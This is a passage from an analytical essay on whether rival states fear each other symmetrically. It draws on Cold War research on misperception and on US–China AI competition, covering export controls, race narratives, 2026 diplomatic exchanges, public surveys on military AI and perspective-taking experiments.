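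Critics of this kind of research often warn against "mirror-imaging", the mistake of assuming that an adversary thinks as you do. The term is distinct from "mirror image". Baroch (1982) made this case about the Soviet Union in *The Mirror-Image Fallacy*, and the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) still devotes a chapter to the fallacy. Frei found the same mistake on both sides. American strategists assumed that Soviet strategists distinguished between "strategic" and "tactical" nuclear weapons as they did. Soviet officials, who would have wanted inspections only to spy, assumed that the Americans wanted them for the same reason. Two rivals can therefore make the same accusations and still reason differently.

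### The perceptual dilemma

In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, the psychologist Scott Plous (1985) studied what the superpowers wanted and what they thought of each other. He surveyed US senators, used stand-ins for the Soviet political elite, and reviewed political declarations from both countries. Researchers had usually modelled the nuclear arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, but Plous suggested that it might be better described as a perceptual dilemma, in which the two sides see different payoffs and neither sees the true ones.

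*The Nuclear Arms Race* (Plous, 1993) describes an arms race in which each side likes mutual reductions best, most wants to avoid disarming while the other arms, and thinks the other would most like to arm alone.

The first table shows the two states' real preferences, and the second shows the same situation as state A sees it. Each cell gives A's ranking, then B's, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Plous's conditions don't determine all the middle rankings, so the missing ones come from the standard trust dilemma and prisoner's dilemma.

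**Real preferences**

| | B disarms | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A disarms | 1, 1 | 4, 2 |
| A arms | 2, 4 | 3, 3 |

**What A believes**

| | B disarms | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A disarms | 1, 2 | 4, 1 |
| A arms | 2, 4 | 3, 3 |

In the second table, B does better by arming whatever A does. A therefore expects B to arm, and arms too to avoid its own worst outcome. B makes the same mistake about A and also arms. Both states get their third-best outcome, although both could have had their best.

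One state's misperception is enough to produce an arms race between two states that would both prefer to disarm. Suppose that B understands A perfectly. B knows that A wants mutual reductions but has misjudged B, so B will expect A to arm and will have to arm too. Such a race therefore doesn't prove that the two states' misperceptions are symmetric.

In 1993 Plous wrote that American and Soviet preferences had resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War, but that recent evidence favoured the perceptual dilemma. In the earlier years, then, each side may have been right to think that the other wanted a one-sided advantage.

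His new evidence included a survey in which members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset estimated what American and Soviet leaders preferred. These legislators have less reason than a senator to flatter either superpower, but they also know less about what the superpowers' leaders want.

A separate Australian study tested Plous's idea on federal parliamentarians and members of a chamber of commerce, the army and peace groups. They saw the relationship between the superpowers as a prisoner's dilemma more often than as a perceptual dilemma, and many regarded both countries as aggressive. This shows that Plous's interpretation was not obvious to people with no direct part in the rivalry, but it does not refute him, because outsiders could share the superpowers' mistaken beliefs about each other.

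### Did the politicians mean what they said?

The politicians in Plous's 1985 survey may have misreported their preferences. A senator who privately wants nuclear superiority has good reason to say that mutual disarmament would be better. Individual senators also do not decide what the government will accept in a negotiation.

States' stated preferences can be misleading. By May 1955, the United States and the Soviet Union were close to agreement on the main terms of a disarmament treaty, but the negotiations failed. Evangelista, in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, used declassified American documents to show that the United States had not wanted an agreement at the time. He describes this as "deadlock", a game in which at least one side prefers a continued arms race to mutual restraint. Correcting the two sides' beliefs about each other would therefore not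 have produced a treaty.

Some evidence comes from real Soviet officials as well as stand-ins. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* describes interviews that an American defence contractor conducted with former senior officials as the Soviet Union was collapsing. They show that Soviet leaders recognized that nuclear war would be a catastrophe but still supported preparations to fight one. American observers who saw only the preparations could easily have missed the fear. However, a leader can dread nuclear war and still want more weapons than the other side, so the interviews support only part of Plous's account.

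### The missile gap

Unlike the perceptual dilemma, which is a mistake about intentions, the missile gap was a mistake about capabilities. The Soviet Union was far behind in long-range missiles, so it had better reason than the United States to worry about a disarming attack, but Khrushchev's boasts hid its weakness.

In 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, American officials publicly revealed that the missile gap did not exist, partly to let Soviet leaders know that Washington no longer believed their claims. The Soviet Union could no longer hide that it was weaker. Americans had been afraid because they overestimated the Soviet force, while Soviet leaders feared an American advantage that was real.

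Such alarms continued after the discovery. An article in The New York Review of Books, written as the SALT II arms treaty neared completion, reviewed twenty years of predictions about the Soviet military threat and argued that they had a poor record.

American officials could also see many threats when they knew they were ahead. In 1962, after the missile gap had disappeared, senior defence and intelligence officials told President Kennedy in a memorandum that the Soviet Union was militarily inferior "under almost all circumstances of war outbreak". In the same memorandum, they warned of Soviet submarine missiles, missile defences and possible weapons in space. Pomeroy (2025) uses this memorandum in *The Damocles Delusion* to illustrate the general claim that feeling powerful makes leaders perceive more threats.

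### Why the stronger side may be more afraid

Most theories of international relations predict that stronger states will feel safer. To test this, Pomeroy asked 880 adults in Beijing in 2021 to imagine leading a country whose neighbour would have a nuclear bomb within six months. Every scenario included a 10 per cent chance that the neighbour would eventually use its nuclear weapons against the participant's country. In half the scenarios, the participant's country was much more powerful than its neighbour and had a 90 per cent chance of destroying the nuclear programme in an attack. In the other half, the two countries were similarly powerful and an attack had a 10 per cent chance of success.

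People who led the powerful country rated the neighbour about a quarter of a point more threatening on a scale from 0 to 10. The effect was larger among those who already believed that other countries often had aggressive intentions towards China.

In 2024 Pomeroy ran a longer version with 1,434 adults in the United States and added a country much weaker than its neighbour. The table gives the average difference between people who led the powerful country and those who led the weak one.

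| Response | Points on scale | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| The neighbour probably has aggressive intentions | 7 | +0.24 |
| Nearby countries will soon develop nuclear weapons too | 7 | +0.15 |
| The situation is urgent | 7 | +0.37 |
| Risky military action now is better than possible losses later | 7 | +0.96 |
| Confidence in one's own assessment of the threat | 10 | +0.45 |
| Support for attacking the nuclear sites | 10 | +1.21 |

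Pomeroy argues that power changes how people think. Weak people have to pay close attention to those who control what happens to them, just as employees often know more about their boss than the boss knows about them. Powerful people can rely on gut feelings, stereotypes and existing beliefs. Leaders tend to be suspicious of rival states, so these shortcuts usually make threats look larger. In the American experiment, measures of intuitive thinking statistically accounted for the whole effect of power on perceived aggressive intentions.

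An alternative explanation is that people look for dangers they can do something about. The powerful country's leader had a 90 per cent chance of stopping the programme, compared with 5 per cent for the weak one, so we would expect the powerful group to be keener to attack. The same difference could explain why that group considered the situation more urgent and was readier to take a military risk, two of the three answers Pomeroy used to measure intuition. It doesn't explain as easily why the group attributed worse intentions to the neighbour, but that effect was only a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

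Evidence from actual elites supports the same conclusion. Pomeroy reanalysed a 2020 survey of 245 members of the Russian elite, including officials, legislators, journalists and business people. Those who thought Russia had become more powerful were more likely to see the United States, NATO and Ukraine as threats. With each extra unit on Pomeroy's index of felt power, the odds of calling the United States a threat roughly doubled. The survey cannot show which belief came first, but in a separate experiment, Americans who read that their country's power had grown over the past ten years perceived more threats than those who read that it had declined.

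Pomeroy also analysed 300 volumes of American diplomatic records from the Cold War, containing more than 142 million words. Descriptions of Soviet, Chinese and Viet Cong threats were more closely associated with words for American strength than with words for American weakness. This is weaker evidence, because officials who see a threat often respond by discussing how strong their country is or should be.

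Earlier experiments do not all agree. David Rousseau and Rocio Garcia-Retamero found in 2007 that people who believed their side was militarily stronger perceived less threat. Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks found that the military balance had no effect on support for an attack, and Dustin Tingley's experiments on rising and declining power had mixed results. Pomeroy's finding therefore seriously challenges the usual view, but the effects are small and there is some evidence against it.

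It also seems to conflict with Jervis's comparison of Britain and Austria, in which the safer country could risk waiting. Both could be right, because a strong state may lose less if it misjudges its rival, but its leaders may also judge the rival less carefully. Whether the stronger side is more afraid overall would then depend on which effect is larger.

If Pomeroy is right, a rising state may fear its rival more than a declining state does. This reverses the commitment problem, in which the declining state has the stronger reason to attack. Two rivals could also be equally afraid because each feels powerful. Pomeroy considers this the most worrying possibility for the United States and China. A government that widened its lead to feel safer could become more fearful.

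### American and Chinese views of each other

Surveys can compare two countries' fears more directly by questioning people in both. The Carnegie Endowment's *Perception and Misperception in American and Chinese Views of the Other* (2015) analysed surveys of elites and the public in the United States and China. It found large gaps between how Americans and Chinese people saw the two countries' basic traits, as we would expect if they held mirror-image views, with each side seeing itself as good and its rival as bad. But people who thought their own country exceptional did not necessarily think badly of the other one.

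Mistrust came largely from education and the media in China, while in the United States it varied with politics. Supporters of the Tea Party, a conservative movement, trusted China very little and wanted tougher economic and military policies toward it, but were less interested than other Americans in interfering in its internal affairs. Many Chinese respondents did not want their country to lead the world, or wanted it to lead only jointly with the United States. Americans who feared a Chinese bid for domination were therefore attributing to China an ambition that a considerable part of its population did not share, though its government might have.

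These findings show more about what the two countries suspect of each other than about whose suspicions are stronger. They are also more than a decade old, and threat perceptions can change quickly. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Public perspectives on nuclear security* (1998), American respondents in 1997 saw China as the main nuclear threat to their country, where they had previously named Russia. Russia still had far more nuclear weapons, so warhead counts alone cannot explain the change.

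The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston, who co-edited the Carnegie volume, argues in *Racism and security dilemmas* (2023) that security dilemmas usually involve mistaken certainty about both sides' intentions, rather than the uncertainty stressed in the standard account. He draws on evidence about ideas of racial and ethnic difference in the United States and China, because racial stereotypes attribute fixed traits, including bad intentions, to a whole people. If he is right, a reassuring action may have little effect, because people who are certain that a rival is hostile will explain it away.

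### Which kind of symmetry does the evidence support?

The studies support the three kinds of symmetry to very different degrees.

| Evidence | Equal strength | Same content | Mutual recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bronfenbrenner's conversations | Not measured | Yes, but from informal evidence | Little sign of it |
| Frei's documents | Not measured | Yes for accusations, less so for expectations | Partial in Washington, very limited in Moscow |
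| Plous's perceptual dilemma | Not measured | Yes, if stated preferences were sincere | No, since each side misreads the other |
| The missile gap | Not measured | No, the two sides' fears had different grounds | Not measured |
| Pomeroy's experiments | Unlikely unless both sides feel equally powerful | Not tested | Not tested |
| Carnegie Endowment's surveys | Unclear | Partly, with different sources of mistrust | Unclear |

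The case for symmetry is strongest for what rival states accuse each other of, and weakest for whether each recognizes that the other feels threatened. A government that hears its rival repeat its own complaints can reasonably suspect that the rival sees it in much the same way, but it cannot infer that the rival is equally frightened.

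## Do the United States and China fear each other's AI in the same way?

Officials in the United States and China each present the other country as the main obstacle to safe AI, but their fears differ. American officials mostly worry that China will overtake them, perhaps by building superintelligence first. Chinese officials mostly complain that the United States is using its lead to hold China back. In both countries, the fears of companies and the public often differ from the government's.

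### How Americans came to fear losing a race

American alarm about Chinese AI began in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, traces who spread that alarm. That year Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would cause American companies to fall behind Chinese ones.

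Fear of losing a race to AGI in particular took hold in Washington under President Biden. Partly because of this fear, his administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. After OpenAI released ChatGPT the next month, more officials came to believe that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to build it would gain a decisive strategic advantage. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in a widely read essay that the survival of the free world was at stake. Rendall and colleagues note that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that year that the United States build AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

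Biden's officials thought that losing the AI race would mean China had AGI first and could dominate the United States. Donald Trump's advisers still talk about a race, but many of them define losing differently. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack", so losing would mean that other countries buy Chinese technology. That would be a serious commercial and political loss, but it would hardly give anyone a reason for a preventive attack.

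Many of the people who promoted the fear also profited from it. Scale AI, which supplies data and software for AI, won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022. In January 2025 its chief executive bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website to warn Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres.

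A financial interest doesn't show that a warning is false or insincere, and the companies' interests conflict. Nvidia, which sells AI chips, calls export controls misguided and argues that America wins by sharing its technology. Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, wants the controls tightened. Speaking for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that chips and chipmaking tools are the most important controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. He had been a technology adviser in Biden's White House, and when people move between government and industry, it is hard to tell in which of the two a fear started.

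Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The article in Transformer draws on a study that its writer produced with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the two sources are not independent. The article's account of who said what is well documented. It is harder to establish that officials would have been less afraid without the companies, because China's 2017 plan and later progress were real.

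### Pressure to sound hawkish

American experts may also sound more afraid of China than they are. *Under Pressure* (Cerny and Truex, 2024) surveyed 495 people in 2023, most of them at think tanks and similar organizations, and interviewed 55 members of the foreign policy community. About 22 per cent of those surveyed said that they or their colleagues had felt social pressure to express certain views on China policy. The pressure was usually towards a more confrontational position, and people with less confrontational views felt it most. Some interviewees said they presented their proposals in terms of threat to make them more persuasive, and one called the result "hawkflation".

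As an experiment within the survey, Cerny and Truex promised half the respondents anonymity and asked the other half to enter their names. This made little difference to the answers overall. But among people who reported pressure, those who gave their names were more likely to call China an enemy and to want it contained quickly. The differences were about a quarter to half a point on a five-point scale.

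The anonymous answers were more moderate than talk of a Washington consensus suggests. After weighting for party allegiance, about 86 per cent of respondents viewed China unfavourably, but only 3 per cent wanted the president to declare a new Cold War. Roughly a third thought the United States had to act quickly to contain China or it and its allies would be in danger, while 43 per cent disagreed. Nearly four in five favoured cooperation on shared concerns.

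The survey is good evidence that some professionals feel pressure, but weaker evidence of how far that pressure distorts policy. Only about 6 per cent of the people Cerny and Truex contacted completed it, and 3 per cent of respondents worked for the government. Some people dropped out when asked for their names. The finding about pressured respondents comes from a subgroup that the researchers had not planned to analyse, and none of the questions concerned AI. Cerny and Truex did not study Chinese professionals, who probably risk more by contradicting their government in public.

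### What Chinese officials say they fear

Chinese officials publicly complain of containment. Washington says that China has made "aggressive, malicious" attempts to copy what American AI systems can do. China replied that the Americans were suppressing Chinese companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press story. Each government therefore sees itself as defensive and the other as aggressive, but the United States complains of theft and China complains of exclusion.

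The difference fits what each side expects from AI. China's main economic planning body compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet in the Communist Party newspaper *People's Daily*. If other states cut a country off from electricity, it would grow more slowly and depend on foreigners, but it would not expect to lose everything as soon as a rival built a better generator. Chinese officials who see AI this way have good reason to resent chip controls, but less reason to fear a sudden American breakthrough.

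China also has reason to fear American military AI. The United States reportedly used AI to select targets in its 2026 air strikes on Iran. But this fear hardly appears in the Chinese statements that news agencies reported in September 2026, which concentrate on containment and global governance. Beijing may worry less about military AI than about chips, or it may prefer not to discuss a military weakness in public.

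Some Chinese officials are openly worried about AI itself. The head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage "AI security risks" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, Associated Press). The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so the phrase can cover foreign attacks and domestic unrest as well as AI that escapes control.

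### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Rendall and colleagues write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They point out that China does not talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to get there first, and that neither country has imposed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. If they are right, China does not share the American fear of losing such a race.

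China's published plans support them. The AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive national AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It focuses mainly on spreading AI through industry, and its most urgent aims are to strengthen the economy and cope with demographic problems. The Chinese government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, as a state-led AGI project would require.

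The evidence against their claim is of several kinds:

- China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which the government released in March 2026, promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The wording is cautious, and the Chinese term can also mean AI with many uses.
- The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said that they want to build AGI.
- Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an NBC News report from October 2025, headlined "China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence".
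- Chinese models are close behind American ones. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, puts the gap in spring 2026 at two to three months, down from more than a year.

The companies' ambitions are the most serious problem for Rendall and colleagues' argument. American companies reached the frontier without a state-led project, so the lack of one in China doesn't show that Chinese companies aren't racing. But Chinese companies have much less money. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Some leading Chinese scientists also doubt that more computing power alone will produce AGI, and think AGI will need a body to act in the physical world.

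Graylin takes the narrow gap between American and Chinese AI as proof that no lead will last, and therefore that a decisive strategic advantage may be unattainable. But the gap won't reassure an American who expects AI to speed up its own development, because even a three-month lead could then grow quickly.

Published plans are also weak evidence about secret ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an American analyst sees a 30 per cent chance that Beijing is secretly racing to superintelligence. If a racing government would leave this goal out of its plans 60 per cent of the time, and a government that was not racing would do so 95 per cent of the time, finding no mention of it would lower the analyst's estimate only to 21 per cent. A huge concentration of chips is harder to hide. If a racing government could conceal one only 20 per cent of the time, and 95 per cent of searches of a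 country that was not racing found nothing, an unsuccessful search would lower the estimate from 30 to 8 per cent. China's use of its computing power is therefore better evidence of whether it is racing than omissions from its published plans.

China may also be holding back only because it lacks chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, says that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese companies because they have fewer chips and less capital. If so, American export controls may have produced some of the restraint that critics of the race narrative cite as evidence against it.

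The two governments' decisions about one Nvidia chip, the H200, give some indication of their priorities. The Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell it to China under certain conditions. The Chinese government then required its companies to get approval before buying it, and Graylin cites remarks by Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, which suggest that China had bought none by the spring of 2026. A belief that computing power would soon decide who ruled the world would have given Washington good reason not to sell the chip and Beijing good reason to buy it.

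Other explanations are possible. Sacks argues that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. Beijing may be accepting a delay now to avoid depending on American suppliers later, as a patient competitor in a long race would also do. Still, the episode suggests that in early 2026 the Chinese government feared dependence more than losing a few months.

Rendall and colleagues' claim therefore fits the Chinese government's visible policy fairly well, but fits Chinese companies less well. China's position could also change. Rendall and colleagues warn that American talk of a race could push China into one, and there is some anecdotal evidence of this. In July 2025, during a conference in Shanghai, the US government released its AI Action Plan, whose opening line describes a race for global dominance. One Chinese participant at the conference said the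 plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

### The exchange of September 2026

A public exchange before a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping shows how the different fears interact. On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for AI companies to slow down. He predicted that swarms of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers agreed to slow down. He wrote that pacing AI worldwide "will require cooperation with China" and that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world.

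He asked Washington to act on the second fear as well as the first. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he wanted the United States to stop selling China powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China.

The first Chinese reply came on Sunday, when the state-run newspaper *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China. On Monday, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only hamper AI governance. *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), an article from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, adds that Altman and Elon Musk had also called for a slowdown that weekend. Guo called for open and inclusive development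 of AI but, in the remarks Xinhua quoted, did not say whether China would slow down too.

Trump rejected the slowdown for the opposite reason. On Sunday he said the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". He has argued that regulation could let China overtake the United States. Amodei and Trump both argued from fear of China, but Amodei wanted to hold China back partly so that American companies could slow down, while Trump wanted those companies to keep going.

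In an earlier interview with Jordan Schneider, host of the podcast *ChinaTalk*, Amodei said that concern about a race and support for export controls "aren't really opposed", and that he worried about the two countries being equally matched. The model in *Racing to the Precipice* partly supports this view, because a leader with a larger lead can take more safety precautions. But in the model by Roussel and colleagues, a competitor that is far behind races even if the frontrunner pauses. Beijing could therefore reject Amodei's proposal even if it shared his fear of losing control of AI.

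Guo was also replying to a company executive, Amodei, rather than to the American government, and the American president had just dismissed Amodei's main proposal. A Chinese official could still have noticed that Amodei's request to restrict chips was close to existing American policy, while no government backed his offer of cooperation.

Some people close to the Chinese government sounded more conciliatory. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference in Beijing that the two countries should "go ahead and build up" dialogue on AI. Trump and Xi met the following week and agreed to use such dialogue, according to *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review.

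### Does either side believe that the other is afraid?

Guo's term "fear-mongering" implies that someone is stirring up fear for a purpose, and some Chinese analysts develop this suspicion at length. An article from a research centre at Fudan University examines the commercial interests and political considerations behind Anthropic's policy proposals, and how far later government measures exposed a gap between technology companies' safety claims and their real interests. Frei found that Soviet officials during the Cold War similarly attributed American talk of a Soviet threat to big business.

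American critics of the AI companies make a similar argument, so Chinese analysts can find plenty of American evidence that the fear is a sales pitch. This may lead Chinese officials to underestimate how many Americans are really afraid.

Some Americans distrust Chinese talk of AI safety just as much. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders discussed international cooperation on AI with two Chinese scientists at a public event. Doug Kelly, who heads an advocacy group funded by Meta, responded that Chinese propaganda was aimed at persuading Americans to stop building data centres, and that politicians who wanted more regulation were "walking right into it". Sceptics in both countries treat the other's warnings about AI as a trick to slow their own country down or shut it out.

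Academics and other commentators show more recognition that each country is reacting to the other. The *Beijing Review* article, by Edemilson Paraná, describes a "technological security dilemma" in which American restrictions encourage Chinese self-reliance, and Chinese advances then make stronger restrictions seem necessary in Washington. Paraná also accepts that OpenAI's arguments about competition with China reflect a real rivalry. The article's publication in a state magazine suggests that Chinese readers may discuss the idea openly, but it doesn't show that Xi or his advisers accept it.

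### What the two publics think

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries about military AI, including 1,000 each in China and the United States. The polling company Ipsos ran the survey between late January and early March 2026. The table gives average answers on a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 means the most trust, support or agreement.

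| Question | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the other country to behave responsibly | 3.22 | 2.90 |
| Trust in one's own country to behave responsibly | 6.17 | 4.64 |
| Support for military AI, averaged over six uses | 5.39 | 4.88 |
| Support for an AI defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention | 4.98 | 4.31 |
| AI's growing role in decisions risks our losing control over our lives | 4.20 | 5.27 |
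| Unchecked AI could threaten humanity's existence | 4.89 | 5.59 |

The two publics distrust each other's countries about equally. Americans are slightly more distrustful, by about a sixth of a standard deviation. Chinese respondents rate their own country and the rival almost three points apart, compared with about 1.7 points for Americans. Chinese respondents may really see the two countries that way, or they may have been careful about criticizing their own government.

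The two publics differ more in how they see AI itself. Americans worry much more about losing control over their lives to it, while Chinese respondents expect more benefits from it and are more willing to let the military use it. In both countries, a system that kills without human intervention was the least popular of the six uses.

Across the nine countries, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of military AI. Jungherr and colleagues had predicted the reverse. They suggest that some respondents may think a dangerous technology is necessary if other states are developing it, which would be a case of the security dilemma in public opinion. But these respondents may instead see AI as powerful, whether its effects are good or bad, and the survey cannot show which explanation is right.

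Distrust of China was not clearly associated with support for military AI in any of the nine countries, including the United States. This counts against the simple explanation that fear of a rival creates such support. In the American sample, people who trusted their own country more were more likely to support military AI.

The survey had no question about fear of the other country's AI, so it measures only distrust and support for weapons. Jungherr and colleagues caution that the country averages are approximate, because people in different countries may use the scale differently. The respondents came from online panels, which tend to miss people who rarely use the internet. Above all, neither public decides its country's AI policy.

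### Private fears

Leaders may be more or less afraid than they say they are. When Trump said that the United States was ahead and must win, he was speaking to voters and companies and arguing against regulation. A leader who privately thought that the country was losing, or that the race hardly mattered, could have said the same. Guo's reply would have served Beijing equally well whether the Chinese government was alarmed by American AI or merely wanted cheaper access to chips.

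Companies have similar reasons to choose their words carefully. In a paper about AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI, and describes the main task as not squandering an existing advantage. The argument may be sincere, but it also favours the company's own position. (Whether differences between the two political systems justify different fears is a separate question.)

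Historians learned much of what they know about Cold War fears decades later, from declassified documents and interviews with former Soviet officials. No comparable sources are available for the current American and Chinese leaders. For now, decisions that require a government to give something up, such as refusing chips that its own companies want, are better evidence of its fears than its spokespeople's statements. But these decisions can have several motives, and they reveal little about how strongly a leader feels.

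## Does taking the rival's perspective reduce fear?

In experiments, taking a rival's perspective has made some people more conciliatory and others more aggressive, and people who try it often misunderstand the other side. Many scholars and politicians have recommended it as a remedy for mutual fear. It is attractive because officials can try it without a treaty, an inspector or the rival's consent.

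### The case for trying

Ralph White, the psychologist whose distinction between empathy and sympathy Baker adopted, recommended empathy to intelligence agencies in 1986. *Effort versus accuracy* (Landau-Wells, 2024) lists him among the writers who think perspective-taking will succeed if people have enough information about the other side.

In 1968 Barbara Muney and Morton Deutsch published a psychology experiment on role reversal, in which people with opposing views argued each other's side in discussions. The hope is that people who have to make an opponent's case will notice fears and grievances they could otherwise ignore.

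Baker interviewed former American officials about relations with Iran between 2009 and 2016, and concluded that empathy can lead officials to moderate their positions, rethink their interests and find more terms both sides could accept. Interviews can show how officials understood their own decisions, but not what they would have decided without empathy.

American politicians have also encouraged perspective-taking. In his inaugural address, President Biden asked Americans to "just for a moment, stand in the other person's shoes". According to *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, a Journal of Politics blog post about research on American attitudes, Hillary Clinton's foreign policy doctrine as Secretary of State included trying to empathize even with enemies.

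The argument for perspective-taking assumes that trying to see the rival's point of view produces understanding, that understanding reduces fear, and that people who are less afraid will choose restraint. Most experiments on the United States and China have not measured understanding or fear. Researchers asked people to take the rival's perspective and then recorded which policies they supported.

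### An experiment in China and the United States

Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran parallel survey experiments in China and the United States in 2016 and published the results in 2024. *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026) describes their method. The scenarios involved conflicts in the South China Sea, near China, and in Hawaii, a US state. To induce perspective-taking, the researchers asked participants to consider the other side's perceptions before giving their own views.

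| | American respondents | Chinese respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Motives they saw behind their own country's actions | Defensive | Defensive |
| Motives they saw behind the other country's actions | Offensive | Offensive |
| View of the other country's intentions | Negative | Far more negative |
| Effect of perspective-taking | More willing to answer de-escalation with de-escalation | More willing to answer de-escalation with escalation |

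The two publics therefore held mirror images of each other, but with unequal hostility, and taking the other side's perspective pushed them in opposite directions. Chinese respondents tended to treat American actions as evidence of how hard the United States would fight rather than of whether China could trust it, and considering the American point of view strengthened this tendency. Anyone who thinks this way will see an American retreat as a sign of weakness.

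Kertzer's summary in *Research*, a list of his publications, is that perspective-taking "can often lead to escalation rather than cooperation". The University of Hong Kong's more cautious summary, in *Professor Kai QUEK*, is that it "can backfire" when people perceive threats to their identities and goals. This version fits the results better, because the exercise did make Americans more conciliatory.

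### Why prior beliefs matter so much

Kertzer and his co-authors argue that international disputes often threaten people's identities and goals, and that this threat brings to mind what they already believe about conflict. People who then try to imagine the rival's thinking use those beliefs.

Suppose the United States withdraws a warship, and a Chinese citizen considers whether China should pull back too or press its advantage. If Washington withdrew the ship to calm the dispute, pulling back is worth 4 to China and pressing on is worth 1. If Washington lost its nerve, pulling back is worth 1 and pressing on 3. With these invented payoffs, pulling back is the better choice if the chance that Washington wanted calm is above 40 per cent.

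A citizen who has not thought about American motives may favour matching what the United States did. After thinking about them, someone who sees a 60 per cent chance that they are defensive has a reason to pull back, while someone who sees a 20 per cent chance has a reason to press on. The exercise gives their existing beliefs more influence over their choice without teaching them anything new about the United States.

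The psychologist Daniel Ames and his colleagues found one source of such beliefs in a study that Abbe describes. American adults said they wanted less military activity in the South China Sea, but generally thought Chinese citizens would prefer to escalate unilaterally. This resembles the perceptual dilemma that Plous found among politicians. Participants who felt similar to Chinese people tended to assume that Chinese people shared their preferences, which psychologists call projection. Those who felt different relied more on a stereotype of Chinese people as competitive and eager to dominate. People can do either without knowing anything about what Chinese citizens want.

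Adopting an outsider's perspective can also worsen people's view of the other group if they identify strongly with their own, as *Social Identification Structures the Effects of Perspective Taking* found in two experiments. One plausible reason is that seeing your country through a rival's eyes may mean seeing it as a bully, and concluding that the rival is malicious is less painful. If so, the exercise could be least reliable among patriotic officials, the people its advocates most want to try it.

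The Chinese respondents' greater wish to escalate does not prove that they misunderstood the United States, since someone who correctly recognizes a hostile rival should become more wary. Kertzer and his co-authors measured what people wanted their governments to do, and had no agreed facts about American intentions to check the respondents' beliefs against.

The American result may also be out of date. Abbe notes that American opinion of China worsened after 2016, partly because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and that the share of Americans who called China an enemy peaked at 42 per cent in 2024. She suggests that Americans might now respond more as the Chinese respondents did. That would follow if prior beliefs determine the direction of the effect, but it is still a guess. American opinion has since recovered a little, with the share viewing China favourably rising from 14 per cent in 2023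 to 27 per cent in 2026.

### Why another analysis found less support for escalation

*Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), a preprint on the South China Sea dispute, reanalyses data from earlier surveys and experiments in China and the United States. It finds, more hopefully, that perspective-taking reduced support for escalation.

How researchers combine their data could explain the difference. In a hypothetical study, perspective-taking lowers support for escalation by 10 percentage points among Americans and raises it by 4 points among an equal number of Chinese respondents. Average support then falls by 3 points, even though the exercise backfired in China.

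Asking different questions could also change the result. Perspective-taking might make people less eager to answer escalation with escalation, but more eager to exploit a retreat. A researcher who combined both responses into a single measure of hawkishness could then find a decline, while one who looked only at responses to a retreat would find an increase. Neither explanation is certain, but if the direction of the effect depends on the analysis, neither result is a firm basis for policy.

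Even the preprint's hopeful result provides little evidence that people became less afraid, because changes in how they perceived the security dilemma explained only a limited part of the effect. They may have favoured a milder policy for some other reason, such as a greater awareness of the harm escalation would do.

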